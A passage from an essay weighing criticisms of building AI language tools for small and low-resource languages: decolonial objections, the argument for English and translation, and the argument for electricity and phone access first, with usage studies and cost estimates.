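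Shakir Mohamed, Marie-Therese Png and William Isaac make a broader version of the argument in *Decolonial AI* (2020), which Bird cites. They find colonial patterns in the use of low-paid workers in poor countries to label data, in the testing of new systems on people with little legal protection, and in rich countries' control over the rules for AI. They want developers to learn from the people affected, but don't call for abandoning the technology.

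The Nigerian philosopher Olúfẹ́mi Táíwò's *Against Decolonisation* (2022) offers a forceful answer to these criticisms, though an indirect one, since the book is not about AI. It argues that critics who see colonialism in everything that came from Europe underrate Africans, who long ago took up many of those things and made them their own. On this view, a Ghanaian engineer who builds a Twi speech recogniser isn't measuring Twi against English, and calling her work colonial insults her. This argument is a good defence of Ghana NLP, but a poor one of a company that decides from abroad what Twi needs.

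Of the five criticisms, Bird's comes closest to rejecting inclusion, because he thinks the standard products are the wrong aim for small oral languages. *It's how you do things that matters* (2024) draws on interviews with researchers who work in Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander communities. It starts from a principle that both sides could accept, that technology for Indigenous languages should first serve their speakers. A team that had planned to add Kunwinjku to a voice assistant might, after asking the speakers, instead spend the money on making the local clinic's system understand Aboriginal English and on recording more tours.

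### English and translation as the cheaper route

The opposite criticism is that developers are doing too much for small languages. *Linguistic Justice for Europe and for the World* (2011), by the philosopher Philippe Van Parijs, set out the underlying case before today's language models existed. It argued for spreading English faster, because people who share a language can organise and argue with one another across borders. English also gives people access to universities and jobs, which a chatbot in Chichewa does not. Good translation strengthens the case, since every improvement to an English model would reach everyone at once, without the need to train a separate model for each language.

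Many early users did choose English. In *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide*, Daepp and Slaughter (2026) studied 686,722 conversations that 54,841 people in 227 countries and territories had with Microsoft's free Copilot chatbot from April to September 2024. In Africa and Asia, the share of users who mostly wrote in English was higher than the estimated share of the population who know it. African languages were almost absent. People rarely used any language in which models scored below about 65 on a standard exam, and models averaged 41 across the five African languages that had scores.

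Daepp and Slaughter, one of whom works for Microsoft, warn against concluding that people should learn English. Their data can't support that conclusion. The study included only people who had at least five conversations, so it leaves out anyone who tried the chatbot in Hausa, got nonsense and left. The 2024 models were also much weaker in most languages than current ones. The study shows that people who know English will use it when the alternative is bad, but not what everyone else would do.

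Translating through English saves less money than the argument from cost suggests, because it also needs local data. A service that turns spoken Chichewa into English and back still needs recordings to recognise the speech, translated sentences to train the translator, and speakers to test both. It saves only the training of a local-language model, which can be cheap. The computing for MORENA, which covers 12 African languages, cost about $40,000.

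For a hypothetical language with five million speakers who know no English, $50,000 of recordings and a $40,000 model would cost $90,000 in total, or about two cents a person. Testing and staff could raise that tenfold, to 18 cents. If English lessons cost even $50 a person, teaching everyone would cost $250 million. A government may have good reason to pay for the lessons, because they would do far more than give people access to AI, but they aren't a cheap substitute for recordings.

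For a language with 2,000 speakers, 50 of whom speak no other, the same $90,000 comes to $1,800 for each person who has no alternative. An interpreter would be better value, and the critics are right about cases like this.

Learning English also takes years, and a farmer with caterpillars in her maize needs an answer this week. Many people have little opportunity to learn a second language. Occhini and colleagues cite UNESCO's estimate that 40% of the world's population has no access to education in a language they speak or understand.

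Translation also loses meaning, even when it contains no mistakes. Bird once tried to ask a Kunwinjku speaker to "do language work" with him, using the word *durkmiri* for "work". The man's fellow rangers burst out laughing, because the word covers ceremonial duties and physical labour, and Bird was proposing to sit and drink tea with a notebook. The sentence would have seemed correct to anyone checking it against a dictionary. Such losses hardly matter in a weather forecast, but they could matter a great deal in a service's questions to a widow about her duties to her husband's family.

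This criticism objects to separate models, not to serving the people they are for, and part of it is sound. A team should test translation first and build something more expensive only where translated answers are worse. Native writers should still write any messages about death, violence or family. The team can also help users who want to learn English. Schoolwork was the most common use of Copilot in most countries, so a tutor that explains an English textbook in Hausa might be more popular than one that uses only English or only Hausa.

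### Electricity and phones first

Chair recalls that before the pandemic, people "laughed" African language researchers out of rooms, saying, "We have a digital access issue." The objection had merit, because a chatbot can't help a village without a phone signal, and the electricity needed for digital access also runs lights, pumps and vaccine fridges.

The figures partly support these critics. *AI Diffusion in Low Resource Language Countries* (Misra, Zamir and colleagues, 2025) uses Microsoft's estimates of the share of working-age people who use AI in 147 countries and territories. The share was 9.9% where the main language is low-resource and 21.3% elsewhere, a gap of 11.4 percentage points. The gap fell to 2.1 points when the researchers compared countries with similar income, electricity, internet access and age structure. So language accounts for less than a fifth of the difference,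 and the rest is associated with wealth, infrastructure and age.

Even the 2.1-point gap is uncertain. The likely range is 0.4 to 3.8 points, and two of the study's four methods couldn't rule out a gap of zero. The study may also understate the effect of language, because it classifies each country by one main language. It counts Benin, Chad and the Democratic Republic of Congo as well served, presumably because French is an official language there, although many people in those countries don't speak it.

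*Measuring AI Diffusion* (2025), from the same Microsoft laboratory, looked at 15 countries where few people are online. About 12% of Zambians use AI, but the figure is 34% among those with internet access. Across the 15 countries, 23% of people with internet access use AI, slightly more than the 20% average elsewhere. This suggests that lack of internet access is the main obstacle to using AI. But Zambians who are already online are probably richer and more likely to know English than those who aren't, so language may become a bigger obstacle as the others get access.

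Suppose Zambia could either double its internet coverage or remove the whole language gap. Doubling coverage would raise the share of people who use AI from 12% to 24%, if newly connected people used it as much as those already online. Removing the language gap would raise it to about 14.5%, by Misra and colleagues' estimate. But doubling coverage costs far more than a few hundred hours of recordings, so a funder with $100,000 may do more good by paying for recordings, while a government with a billion dollars should mostly build networks.

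Language also affects how useful an internet connection is. Daepp and Slaughter cite earlier research in Egypt, where a lack of material in their own language limited what people could do online. Collecting speech and training people to check it takes years, so if a country waits for full internet coverage before starting this work, its newly connected citizens will have to wait again.

The objection is about what should come first, so it doesn't reject inclusion, and designers can address much of it. A service can work over ordinary phone calls that the operator pays for, so callers need neither a smartphone nor data. It can store its most common answers on a cheap offline device, or go through agents who carry a charged phone, as Ulangizi does. Before building anything, the team should visit and count how many of the intended users can make a call on a normal day. If most can't, it should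 spend the budget on solar chargers and handsets, or on another human adviser.
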